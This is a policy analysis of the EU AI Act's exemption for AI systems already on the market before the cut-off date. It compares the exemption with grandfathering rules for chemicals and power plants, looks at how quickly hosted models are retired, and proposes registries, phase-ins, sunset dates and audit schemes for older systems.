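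Huber gave the example of a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests. If the manufacturer expects to earn only $19 million from it, it will never apply for a licence, even if the pesticide is completely safe. Farmers will keep using older products, some of which may be more dangerous. Huber was hostile to much federal safety regulation, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

The chemical record is consistent with the idea that testing requirements discourage new products. Before REACH, the EU required test data on new substances, and companies introduced about 135 a year. The United States required no testing, and roughly 700 new chemicals a year joined its inventory. The two systems counted chemicals differently and covered different markets, so testing costs may explain only part of the gap.

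*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) gives a simple model of when a firm replaces a machine. The firm buys the machine at price M and earns net revenue NR from it each year. The machine's maintenance cost, C(t), rises with age, and the firm retires the machine when C(t) reaches NR. A rule that covers only new machines raises M, so firms will buy new ones only if NR rises too. Owners of old machines also earn the higher revenue without paying for the new controls, so they run their machines longer.

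Software doesn't wear out, but it falls behind newer software. Let G(t) be what a company would gain by replacing a product t years after launch, once it has paid the ordinary costs of building and installing the new one. Let K be the compliance cost that the replacement triggers. The company keeps the exempt product as long as

G(t) < K

Suppose a new version's advantage grows by g each year and switching ordinarily costs D. The net gain from switching after t years is then G(t) = gt − D. With no new duties, the company would switch after D/g years. If duties apply only to new products and add K to the cost of switching, the company would wait (D + K)/g years, so the old product would last K/g years longer.

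The figures below are invented. In both cases D is €400,000 and K is €600,000.

| | Slow-changing credit-scoring program | Fast-changing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the gain from replacement (g) | €100,000 | €1,200,000 |
| Replacement if there were no new duties | After 4 years | After 4 months |
| Replacement when only new products have duties | After 10 years | After 10 months |
| Extra life of the old product | 6 years | 6 months |

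The same compliance cost keeps the credit-scoring program in use twelve times as long as the chatbot. In practice, K would probably fall as standards appear and assessors gain experience. G would be higher if buyers paid more for a compliant product.

G would be lower if the company could improve the old product without losing the exemption. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that an exemption gives owners a reason to keep old plants running, and a stronger reason if they can modernise those plants without meeting the new standards. By the same reasoning, a company that can retrain an exempt hiring tool every year has little to gain from replacing it.

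### What happened to power plants and cars

Since 1977, US law has required new coal boilers to meet strict limits on sulphur dioxide, which in practice has meant installing expensive scrubbers. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them. Lawmakers expected these boilers to close after about 30 years. Yet *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 40% of the boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

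Researchers compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences in the boilers and in other pollution rules. An exempt boiler was 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive each year and ran for about 800 more hours a year. If an extra 1.5% of boilers had closed every year, about a quarter would have gone after twenty years. By a rough calculation, the exemption caused up to $65 billion of damage in 1998 alone. The exemption had less effect where states had strict sulphur rules of their own, which suggests that data protection and equality law could also reduce the advantage of an exempt AI system.

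Stavins reviews similar findings from other industries. In organic chemicals, exemptions kept otherwise unprofitable plants open and slowed improvements in air quality. Strict emission standards for new cars in 1981 cut sales by 2% to 5% over five years, because some drivers kept their old cars. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but 4.5% lower by 1990, as drivers replaced their old cars. Stavins concludes that exemptions do the most harm when a product naturally lasts a long time and newer versions are much cleaner.

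The evidence on change triggers is weaker. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal plants, found some evidence that owners invested less when they risked losing their exemption, but no discernible effect on how the plants operated. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that AI companies will leave faults in place to stay exempt.

An exemption can also be the right policy. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, imagines a factory that installed a scrubber five years ago, before a better one came out. Replacing it would cost the full price of the new scrubber and remove only a little more pollution. A new factory should install the better one, but letting the old factory keep its scrubber may be best.

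This argument covers only precautions that last. Inspecting a tank for leaks costs the same every year whether the tank is old or new, so Shavell sees no reason to exempt old tanks from new inspection rules. He also criticises the power plant exemption for lasting so long and for letting owners modify their plants significantly.

Shavell does not discuss AI, but his argument might justify exempting an old hiring tool from a complete redesign. It gives much less support for exempting the tool from regular bias tests, logging and human oversight, which are mostly ongoing work. The AI Act exempts older systems from both kinds of duty.

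### Hosted models usually disappear first

A *hosted* model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. Developers retire these models quickly. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's and Google's equivalent lists, and, for GPT-4, *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The second column gives the date of the specific version, which can be later than the model's first launch.

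| Model | Version date | Shutdown | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
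| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |

By mid-June 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn every Claude model launched before 2 August 2025 from its own platforms, more than a year before the AI Act's deadline for those models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027. A list that a developer posted on a forum in July 2026 shows no other OpenAI chat models from before 2 August 2025 that would still be running by then.

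The two-year phase-in will therefore in effect exempt many hosted models completely, because their providers will withdraw them before any duties apply. REACH gave companies up to eleven years, but many chemicals stay in use for decades, so the deadlines still applied to them. The exemption for AI matters less than it seems, because the replacement models came out after the cut-off date and their providers have had duties from the first day.

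Developers have a strong reason to switch. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. Anthropic also needs the computing capacity for new ones. In the replacement condition, then, g is large. K is probably modest for each additional model, because a developer can reuse much of its copyright policy and safety procedure across models.

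Customers can delay a model's retirement. OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after some subscribers asked for more time, and set its final removal for 13 February 2026. Companies that use GPT-4o through the API will have it for another eleven months. OpenAI may also let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host. A few old models could therefore remain in use out of public view.

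Use of a model generally falls before it is shut down. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked how often researchers used 62 language models. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak. Lifespans shrank by 23% with each later year of release. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have a lifespan less than half as long.

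Quick retirement also removes evidence. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of those that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% relied on at least one that the developer had since shut down. Nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service. A toxicologist can still test a chemical that left the market decades ago. But investigators trying to find out in 2029 why a hosted model, since retired, had given bad medical advice in 2025 would need the developer to have kept a copy, as Anthropic has promised to do.

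### Hiring, credit and medical systems

Few published figures show how long hiring, credit and medical AI systems stay in use, so any estimate has to rest on how these products work. A hospital that replaces a diagnostic program has to connect the new one to its records and retrain its staff. A bank has to check that a new scoring program predicts defaults at least as well as the old one. This work makes D large, and the yearly improvement may be small, since a program that scores loans acceptably can keep doing so for years. By the replacement condition, an exemption should preserve these systems the longest.

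Makers and users also decide separately whether to retire an exempt system. A company may stop selling it while its customers keep using their copies, which the exemption also covers.

How long a system stays exempt depends heavily on what it runs on. Suppose a recruitment company launches a CV-screening tool in June 2027 on a hosted model released the same month. If the supplier retires the model after 16 months, the company will need a new one by October 2028. Fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular task) would not help, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model underneath. Switching to a different model would very likely count as a significant change of design, which would end the tool's exemption little more than a year after launch.

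The recruitment company might not have long to prepare. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI gives at least six months for most of its main models. Either notice period could be too short for a company that has never documented its system or tested it for bias. Regulators may then face pressure to treat the switch to a new model as routine maintenance.

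Some companies switch long before they have to. GitHub (2026) announced in January that its programming assistant, Copilot, would drop GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in February, about six months after both models came out. OpenAI was still offering GPT-5 to other customers in early December. But programmers quickly notice a better model, whereas a personnel department may not be able to tell whether a new CV-screening tool chooses better employees.

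No supplier can force a change on a credit-scoring program that uses the vendor's own statistical model, or on a tool built on a model that the vendor has downloaded and runs on its own servers. The exemption therefore gives vendors a reason to prefer components that nobody else can retire. This is an inference from the rules and the retirement schedules, and there is no evidence yet that vendors have chosen their models for this reason.

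Systems for public authorities are different because they must comply by August 2030 in any case. Replacing one before then means complying a few years earlier at most, so the owner has much less reason to keep the old version.

### Models that anyone can keep

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model for as long as they like, even if the developer loses interest or goes out of business.

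Meta's Llama models show that use of such a model can collapse by one measure and continue by another. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later, though the data covered only the ten most popular open models each month. But developers still used Llama as the base for about 10% of the new modified models on Hugging Face, even though Meta had released few models in the previous year.

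No one knows how many old copies are still running. Download counts don't show it because, as Lambert and Brand note, a large organisation may download a model once and use that copy for everything. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads they tracked. Many of these are small enough to run on modest hardware, so their users don't depend on a cloud company that might withdraw them.

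Trišović's results suggest that most users move on from old models even when open weights would let them keep using them. After adjusting for release year, she found that open models did not remain popular in research for noticeably longer than closed ones. The remaining users could still matter if they include a hospital, or a criminal who prefers a model without newer safeguards.

Legally, older downloadable models have the same August 2027 deadline as hosted ones, but in practice it can be hard to find someone to meet it. Meta can still publish a summary of Llama's training data, but a start-up that has closed cannot, and a hobbyist who modified its model may know nothing about the original data. The Commission can order a recall, but that will not delete the copies on other people's computers.

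REACH deals better with companies closing because every manufacturer and importer needs its own registration. If the company that first registered a solvent closes, any other company that makes or imports it still has a duty to the authorities. The AI Act places the duties for a general-purpose model mainly on its original provider, so the model can stay in use after the company mainly responsible for it has closed.

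### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Unlike a chemical, whose properties stay the same even though people may take decades to discover them, an old language model can do more when somebody connects it to new software. By 2028, a model from 2024 that could only write text might be able to search the web, run programs and send emails through tools that other people have built. Its weights would be unchanged, but a safety test from 2024 would be little help in judging the risks of using it this way. This matters most for downloadable models, because hosted ones rarely stay in service long enough.

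The main difference in AI's favour is that models can be tested faster than chemicals. A toxicity study can take 90 days or more, and longer animal studies may take years, but a developer can put thousands of test questions to a model in a few hours. Missing safety data are therefore harder to excuse for an old model than they were for an old chemical, as long as somebody still has the model. Speed helps less with harms that appear only in use. For example, finding out whether a hiring tool treats people with career breaks unfairly may require the results for a large number of real applicants.

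Hosted models are also much easier to withdraw than PFAS, which remain in water and blood long after a factory stops making them. After Anthropic retires a model from its own platforms, every request to it there fails. Easy withdrawal weakens the case for a long exemption, because the Commission could let an old model stay on sale while it investigates and still remove it within a day. Downloaded models are more like PFAS because nobody can collect every copy, though unused copies do no harm.

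Because of these differences, chemical history is a poor guide to hosted models but a better one to slow-changing systems inside hospitals, banks and personnel departments. Power plants may be a closer precedent for those systems, because plant owners also had to choose between keeping an exempt asset and paying for a compliant one.

### The predicted rush before December 2027

In the interviews Soares published in April 2026, Sergey Lagodinsky warned that companies had an incentive to launch their riskiest systems before the high-risk duties begin, because those systems have the most obligations. Bram Vranken thought some companies might rush out risky products to save compliance costs. Both were forecasts, and Soares gave no examples of companies doing this.

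Under the replacement condition, the companies that keep a product longest seem to have the most to gain from launching early. In the invented example above, a company that launches before the cut-off date pays K only when it later replaces the product. If it can earn 8% a year on its money, putting off a €600,000 bill for ten years saves it about €320,000 in today's money, and the maker of the credit-scoring program might hurry for that. Putting the bill off for ten months saves only about €37,000, and the maker of the chatbot would probably lose more than that by launching an unfinished product. A company that never replaces its product saves the whole €600,000.

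The last-minute flood of pre-registrations under REACH is only a partial precedent, because companies could secure the later deadlines by sending in a form, which costs far less than launching an AI system. But since one unit exempts the rest of its type and model, a single sale in November 2027 might be enough to secure the exemption. If there is a rush, it will probably come late and include many systems with only one or two customers.

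There is no good evidence of a rush so far, but the cut-off date is still a year away. The amendment that moved it is only a few months old, so any company that reacted to it would still be developing its product. A rush could be hard to detect even in 2027, because providers of exempt systems do not have to enter them in the EU database. Researchers would have to count product announcements and sales contracts instead. The clearest sign would be an unusually large number of launches in autumn 2027, followed by a sharp fall in early 2028. If launches stayed level across the cut-off date, the prediction of a rush would be wrong.

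### Predictions for the three kinds of AI

The predictions below are inferences from the evidence above.

*Hosted general-purpose models* will mostly be withdrawn before their exemption ends on 2 August 2027. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will probably have stopped general sale on their own platforms of nearly all the language models they launched before August 2025. Google is the least certain of the three, because as of May 2026 it had promised to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro available until October but had not set a date for withdrawing it. The prediction would be wrong if any of these developers still sold several such models to ordinary customers after the deadline, or if many of the models remained in wide use through dedicated capacity.

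How long *high-risk systems* stay exempt will depend on who controls the model inside them. Most exempt systems that depend on a hosted model will probably lose their exemption by the end of 2030, unless regulators treat replacing the model as routine maintenance. Systems that run on the vendor's own model or on downloaded weights will often still be exempt in 2032, particularly in credit and medicine. This forecast would be less credible if most vendors had by 2032 registered their older products in the EU database and completed the required assessments, or if authorities had treated ordinary retraining as a significant change.

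Downloadable models from before August 2025 will probably remain in use after the 2027 deadline, and many of the less well-known ones will have no published training summary. They will account for a small share of all AI use, but authorities will know little about who is using them or for what. Researchers can check part of this prediction because Hugging Face records which model each modified version came from. The problem would be much smaller than predicted here if these models accounted for less than 1% of new modified versions by August 2028, or if nearly all of those still being downloaded had adequate summaries.

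## Transition rules that would keep deployed AI in view

Lenders, hospitals and users of downloaded models are the most likely to keep using old AI systems for years after newer ones have to comply with the AI Act. Different transition rules could bring these older systems under scrutiny without forcing them all off the market at once. No government has tried such rules together on AI, so the case for each rule is an inference from how similar rules worked for chemicals.

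### Fixing the cut-off date

Canada's chemicals law counts a substance as existing if it was in use between January 1984 and December 1986, while the government was still preparing the original Act. REACH relied mainly on a list that closed in 1981. Companies could not have gotten a substance onto either list by rushing it to market just before the law took effect. The AI Act instead ties its cut-off date to the start of the high-risk duties, so companies can keep launching exempt systems until December 2027 or later.

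Lawmakers could set the cutoff at the day they publish a proposal. A hiring tool launched during the negotiations would then have to comply once the duties began, just like one launched afterwards. The drawback is that a proposal can change a great deal before it becomes law. The EU proposed the AI Act in 2021. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) recounts that the EU made major revisions at a late stage because of ChatGPT. A company that launched a chatbot in 2022 could not have learned its eventual duties from the 2021 draft.

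The day of adoption is probably a better choice, because companies can read the final text by then. Some might still hurry to launch before the vote, but they would have to guess its date. For the existing EU exemption, lawmakers could at least restore a fixed calendar date.

### A compulsory list

Authorities have no list of exempt high-risk systems. Yet *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" when discussing systems that their providers consider low-risk. The argument for registration is stronger for exempt high-risk systems.

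The EU could give providers six months to list their exempt systems, and end the exemption for any system they left out. Each entry would give the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, its date of first sale, the model it runs on, and the number of people it assessed in the past year. It would also include a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software's files. If the provider later claimed that the design had not changed, an authority could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was comparing the current version with the version the provider had listed.

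This would be cheap. If an entry took four hours of work at €60 an hour, listing 1,000 systems would cost €240,000 in total.

The main risk is that AI companies could list unfinished products to reserve an exemption, producing a padded list like the one ECHA got from pre-registration. Asking for proof of a paying customer and recent use would prevent most of this. A harder problem is that a company may not realise its product is high-risk, for example if it makes shift-planning software that also ranks staff. Losing the exemption at once would be a harsh penalty for an honest mistake, so the law could allow late entries for a year in return for a higher fee.

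### How Canada sorted 23,000 chemicals

Once a list exists, somebody has to decide which products to examine first. REACH had companies work out their own deadlines from volume and known hazards, while Canada had government scientists set the priorities.

A 1999 law required Canadian government scientists to sort every existing substance within seven years. The Government of Canada's *Categorization of chemical substances* puts the number at more than 23,000, while Health Canada's *The Health-Related Components of Categorization of the Domestic Substances List (DSL)* gives about 22,400. The scientists looked for substances that were toxic and either broke down very slowly or built up in living things, and for those to which people might have the greatest exposure. They used information from industry, academic research and other countries, so companies did not first have to prepare a dossier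 for each substance.

Canada finished by the September 2006 deadline and became the first country to complete such an exercise. About 4,000 substances needed further attention, and roughly 19,000 needed no action for the time being.

The government then began assessing the priorities, aiming to finish by 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Status of Chemicals Management Plan prioritized substances*. It narrowly missed that date. Health Canada's *Horizontal Evaluation of the Chemicals Management Plan* (2024) reports that officials had dealt with 4,144 of 4,363 priority substances, or 95%, by the spring of 2023. (The total exceeds 4,000 probably because officials added substances that narrowly missed the criteria but raised health concerns.) That is about 250 substances a year, compared with the roughly seven implied by the EPA's legal minimum. The comparison overstates Canada's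 lead, because Canada used rapid screening for some substances, whereas the EPA's figure is for full evaluations.

The work also led to controls. The industry website canadianchemistry.ca (2023) reports more than 450 substances that met the legal criteria for toxicity and more than 100 measures to deal with them. If all 450 came from the priority list, about one in nine of the substances assessed needed control.

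The sorting rested on weak evidence. The Government of Canada's *Overview of the Existing Substances Program* acknowledges that most substances on the list had little or no experimental data, so some of the 19,000 may have escaped attention only because nobody had tested them. The government could demand data, including new tests, but Health Canada's evaluators found that officials struggled to get survey responses from some industries and lacked information on exposure. Some academics and campaigners told the evaluators that the programme required too much proof before calling a chemical toxic. Funding had not grown, and the evaluators noted that many substances in commerce had still not been addressed.

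The Canadian government published its next list of priorities in the Canada Gazette (2025). The list covers 14 substances and 16 groups, and ministers must review the plan at least every eight years. Anyone may ask them to add a substance. One of the 14 is methylene chloride, the solvent whose American restrictions a court struck down in September 2026. Canada had already listed it as toxic but wanted to study its risks further.

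An AI authority could copy the Canadian method at a much smaller scale. Sorting a thousand short entries by purpose and number of people affected might take a few officials several weeks. The main advantage over a phase-in is that most companies would not have to prepare a full file. But officials cannot tell from a short entry which of two hiring tools is biased, just as Canadian scientists could not recognise an untested carcinogen. Sorting would work better if each entry came with some test results. An eight-year review cycle would also be far too slow for software.

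### What should play the part of tonnage

Three possible substitutes for tonnage in AI are the amount of computation used in training, the number of people affected, and the area of use.

| Measure | Who can work it out | What it misses | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The developer, from its records | Efficient models; how people use the model | A first filter for general-purpose models |
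| People affected per year | The vendor of a hosted system; often nobody for downloaded copies | Rare but very serious uses | Exposure to high-risk systems |
| Area of use | Anyone who knows the purpose | Differences between good and bad systems in the same area | Severity of possible harm |

Computation is the usual measure for general-purpose models, but it has become less reliable. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That total includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

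Anthropic supported 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute as a starting threshold for regulation when it backed California's SB 53. The Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, now thinks a law that relies on this threshold alone can miss capable models. He said the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵, which is also the EU's figure for models with systemic risk.

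A lower threshold helps for now, but better algorithms will eventually let developers build equally capable models below it. In a phase-in, an old, inefficient model could then exceed the threshold and face an early deadline, while a newer and more dangerous one fell below it and got more time.

Kaplan discusses another measure, *pretraining loss*, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It tracks a model's ability more closely than computation does, but it leaves out whatever the model learns in later training. Kaplan considers using it to pace the development of new models, and it would be of little use for ranking hiring tools.

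For high-risk systems, the computation used in training is almost irrelevant to exposure. A small statistical program that took very little computation to train could score 400,000 job applicants a year. The number of people affected is a better measure, probably better than tonnage was for chemicals, and a vendor that runs the system on its own servers can count them. This measure fails when a system affects few people but can do them great harm, as with an alarm in an intensive care unit.

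Area of use can fill that gap. Unlike a chemical's hazards, it is usually clear without testing. But providers have some influence over the classification. Under the 2026 amendment, whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider intended, so a company may describe the component as a convenience feature. Guha and colleagues note that regulators may struggle to distinguish AI from older software that supports medical decisions.

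A workable order would combine area of use with the number of people affected. The thresholds below are invented for illustration. Systems that assess more than 100,000 people a year would go first, along with any whose errors could cause death or loss of liberty. Systems that assess 10,000 to 100,000 people would come next, followed by the rest. A recruitment tool that scores 400,000 applicants and an intensive care alarm covering 2,000 patients would both be in the first group, while a program that checks 3,000 pupils for cheating would be in the last.

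Some companies would try to stay below the thresholds. Guha and colleagues describe how Nvidia responded to American export controls on powerful chips by designing slower ones it could still legally sell. An AI vendor might sell the same program under several names. The law should therefore count all the people assessed by the same design across a corporate group, which would also avoid part of the problem REACH had with substances sold by many small suppliers.

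### Registries that start with the next model

Most proposals for AI registries would leave out models already in use. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) suggested a threshold slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training and known capabilities, and using an unregistered model above the threshold would be illegal. OpenAI would probably not have had to register GPT-4, and it kept a version of the model available until October 2026.

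McKernon and colleagues would also leave out existing models, partly to spare developers retroactive work. Their sample thresholds, one of which is 10²⁶ operations, are meant to exclude everything deployed before 2024. A registry using only that threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, though some might have qualified under other criteria, such as skill at cyberattacks. McKernon and colleagues expected governments would have to keep revising the numbers.

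Both proposals are meant to inform governments about the frontier, so leaving out older models is reasonable. But their own argument still applies to those models. Hadfield and colleagues complained in 2023 that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose about existing models, and a registry of only next-generation models would not have changed that. The omission matters less now that developers retire hosted models quickly, but it still matters for models people can download and keep.

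Registries for AI in use exist on a small scale. New York City set one up in 2019 for algorithms that help its agencies make decisions, and entries include the date an agency began using the tool. US federal agencies have had to compile inventories of their AI uses, and large agencies managed this more easily than small ones. China requires certain providers to file details within ten days of publishing an algorithm. The United States had no registration system specifically for AI when Hadfield wrote her 2026 paper.

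Her proposal would also require buyers, as well as sellers, to check that a model was registered, as employers check that a worker has the right to work. This rule would suit existing systems. If it applied to the list of exempt systems, a bank could not lawfully use an unlisted credit-scoring program, and thousands of customers would help a small authority enforce the rule. The check would mean extra work for every buyer, including small shops that use a hiring tool twice a year, so they would need a public website where they could look up a product in a minute.

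### A small file first

The rules could require a minimum file for each exempt AI system, due perhaps six months after the system is listed. Comparable to the six kinds of data the EPA looked for in its 1998 review, the file would include the system's latest accuracy results, its error rates for the main groups of people it assesses, any serious incidents, and an explanation of who can overrule it. The full technical documentation would be due later, on a date that depended on the system's group.

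The tests might take several weeks and need sensitive data. To find out whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually has to know the ethnicity of some of the people assessed. The 2026 amendment allows companies to use such data to look for bias under strict conditions, but does not require them to. Providers of exempt systems may be unable to rely on this permission because the Act does not otherwise apply to them, so a law that required the tests should extend the permission to these providers.

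Without agreed standards, companies could choose whichever test made their product look best, and the results would often be impossible to compare. This is a serious objection, but an official who saw that a company had reported no results for women, or had tested only on its own staff, would still know what to investigate first.

The law that requires a small AI file should also set the deadline and contents of the full file, to avoid the long wait for full data that followed Britain's first listing of chemicals.

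### Sunset dates and missed deadlines

Lawmakers could give every exempt system a sunset date, as they did for systems intended for public authorities. It might fall five years after the cut-off. Companies would then have to redesign, certify or withdraw their older products. Some would withdraw harmless products that sold too little to justify the cost, as happened in the EU's pesticide review.

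Companies could fairly object that they launched their systems under a law that promised an open-ended exemption. Five years' notice answers much of this objection by giving them time to earn back what they spent. As Shavell's argument implies, the objection is also weak against listing and regular testing, which do not require a company to rebuild anything.

A sunset date is useful only if lawmakers keep to it, and uncertainty about the requirements could undermine it, as it did Britain's chemical deadlines. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin. If such documents are late again, companies will have a good argument for another delay. The law could start the five years when the last essential standard appears, but then any delay in the standards would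 also extend the exemption. A fixed date with individual extensions, such as REACH gave to companies still waiting for test results, seems safer.

The law must also specify what happens to a product if its provider misses the deadline. Hadfield suggests that suspending a model's registration could work as an off-switch, with customers' software perhaps checking the registration each time it calls the model. This would be effective, but switching off a hospital's triage system overnight could injure patients. A government that foresaw that risk would probably postpone the deadline for everyone.

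A milder penalty would be easier to apply. A company would lose the right to sell to new customers the day after it missed a deadline. Existing customers would have six months to find a replacement, and hospitals could apply for more time. The product could stay on sale if the company submitted its file on time but the authority was late in examining it.

### Renewal and checks

A file about software can become outdated within months. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or update their entries twice a year, and register a version as part of a new family if they deploy it more than two years after the original registration. For exempt high-risk systems, a yearly confirmation and a full renewal every three years might be enough. The renewal should include new test results and a comparison with the version on sale at the cut-off date.

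With 1,000 systems, an authority would receive about 333 renewals a year. Companies could resubmit old files with a new date, as they could have under the EU's abandoned ten-year limit on chemical registrations, so somebody would have to read at least some of the renewals.

If regulators checked 20% of files, the minimum that REACH sets, 1,000 AI files would require 200 checks. If each took ten working days at €500 a day, they would cost €1 million and occupy about nine people for a year. A fee of €1,000 per system would cover this, with a reduction for small firms.

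Officials can meet a quota by checking easy files, so each group of AI systems would need its own minimum. Half of the checks should be random, because targeted checks like ECHA's cannot show how common faults are. A random sample of 100 from 1,000 AI files would give the overall failure rate to within about nine percentage points, enough to show whether it had fallen from one in four to one in twenty.

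### A thousand systems after five years

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of these rules. Suppose 1,000 high-risk systems built for private customers are on sale at the cut-off date. Over the next five years, their makers withdraw 200, significantly redesign 300 and leave 500 unchanged, so 800 remain on sale. When a duty applies, 90% of systems get listed and 80% get full documentation. Authorities check 20% of the documented systems, a share borrowed from REACH.

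Under the present EU rule, only the 300 redesigned systems have to comply. Under a phase-in, all systems must be listed in the first six months, and documentation is due after one, two or four years, depending on the group. Under an exemption with a five-year sunset, the unchanged systems have no obligations until the exemption expires.

| Rule | Listed | Documented | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present EU rule | 270 | 240 | 48 |
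| Three-stage phase-in | 720 | 640 | 128 |
| Five-year sunset, the day before it takes effect | 270 | 240 | 48 |
| Five-year sunset, the day after | 720 | 640 | 48 |

The sunset eventually produces as many files as the phase-in, but 400 of them arrive at once, unexamined. Under the phase-in, the systems that affect the most people would already have had files for four years. If lawmakers postponed the sunset by a year, authorities would still have only 240 files.

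The result for the present rule depends heavily on how many systems count as redesigned. If regulators treated every new underlying model as a significant change, that number might be 600 instead of 300. Authorities would then have 480 documented systems and would have checked 96. If regulators were lenient and only 50 systems counted, with withdrawals unchanged, authorities would have 40 documented systems and would have checked eight. The phase-in figures stay the same in both cases because the duties apply whether or not a system changes.

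The calculation assumes that companies treat their products the same way under every rule. An exemption without an end date would probably discourage companies from redesigning their products, so the present rule might do worse than in the table. A phase-in might also lead companies to withdraw more than 200 systems, including some useful ones.

### Models with no active provider

When the company that made a downloadable model no longer exists, lawmakers could follow REACH and give duties to whoever supplies the model to others, such as a business that builds a product on it or sells access to it.

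Such a business cannot reconstruct the training data, but it can test the model for its own purpose and report the results. Several businesses that use the same model could share the tests and their cost, as chemical companies did with animal studies. Websites that host model files could mark a model as having no responsible provider, which would warn a hospital before it built anything on that model.

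This could deter small companies from using free models that work well. A duty limited to high-risk uses would avoid most of that harm and leave hobbyists alone, but it would also miss private copies. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it downloads a model for internal use, and authorities would struggle to enforce such a rule. They could enforce it against a bank or a hospital through existing supervisors, but probably not against a criminal running a model on a laptop.

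### Small firms and poor files

Small AI companies could face disproportionate costs, as small chemical companies did under REACH. Guha and colleagues warn that disclosure rules can favour large companies, which find them easier to follow. The 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simpler method of quality management that only microenterprises could use before.

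A company's headcount is a poor guide to how much testing its product needs, because five people can sell a tool that scores a million applicants. Small companies could instead get lower fees, ready-made templates and an extra year for documentation, but every company would still have to provide basic test results. A company that could not afford the basic tests would have trouble showing that its product worked.

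More files would not necessarily mean better information. If half of the 640 files in the phase-in example had serious gaps, 128 random checks would find about 64 of the 320 bad ones. A buyer could not tell the other 256 from good files. The public list should therefore state whether anyone has examined each file, and it should never present a listing number as a mark of approval.

If a check found a serious gap in a file, authorities could also make the company pay for a second check and examine the files for its other products. A company with ten exempt systems would then have a reason to prepare all ten files properly, even if it expected officials to open only two.
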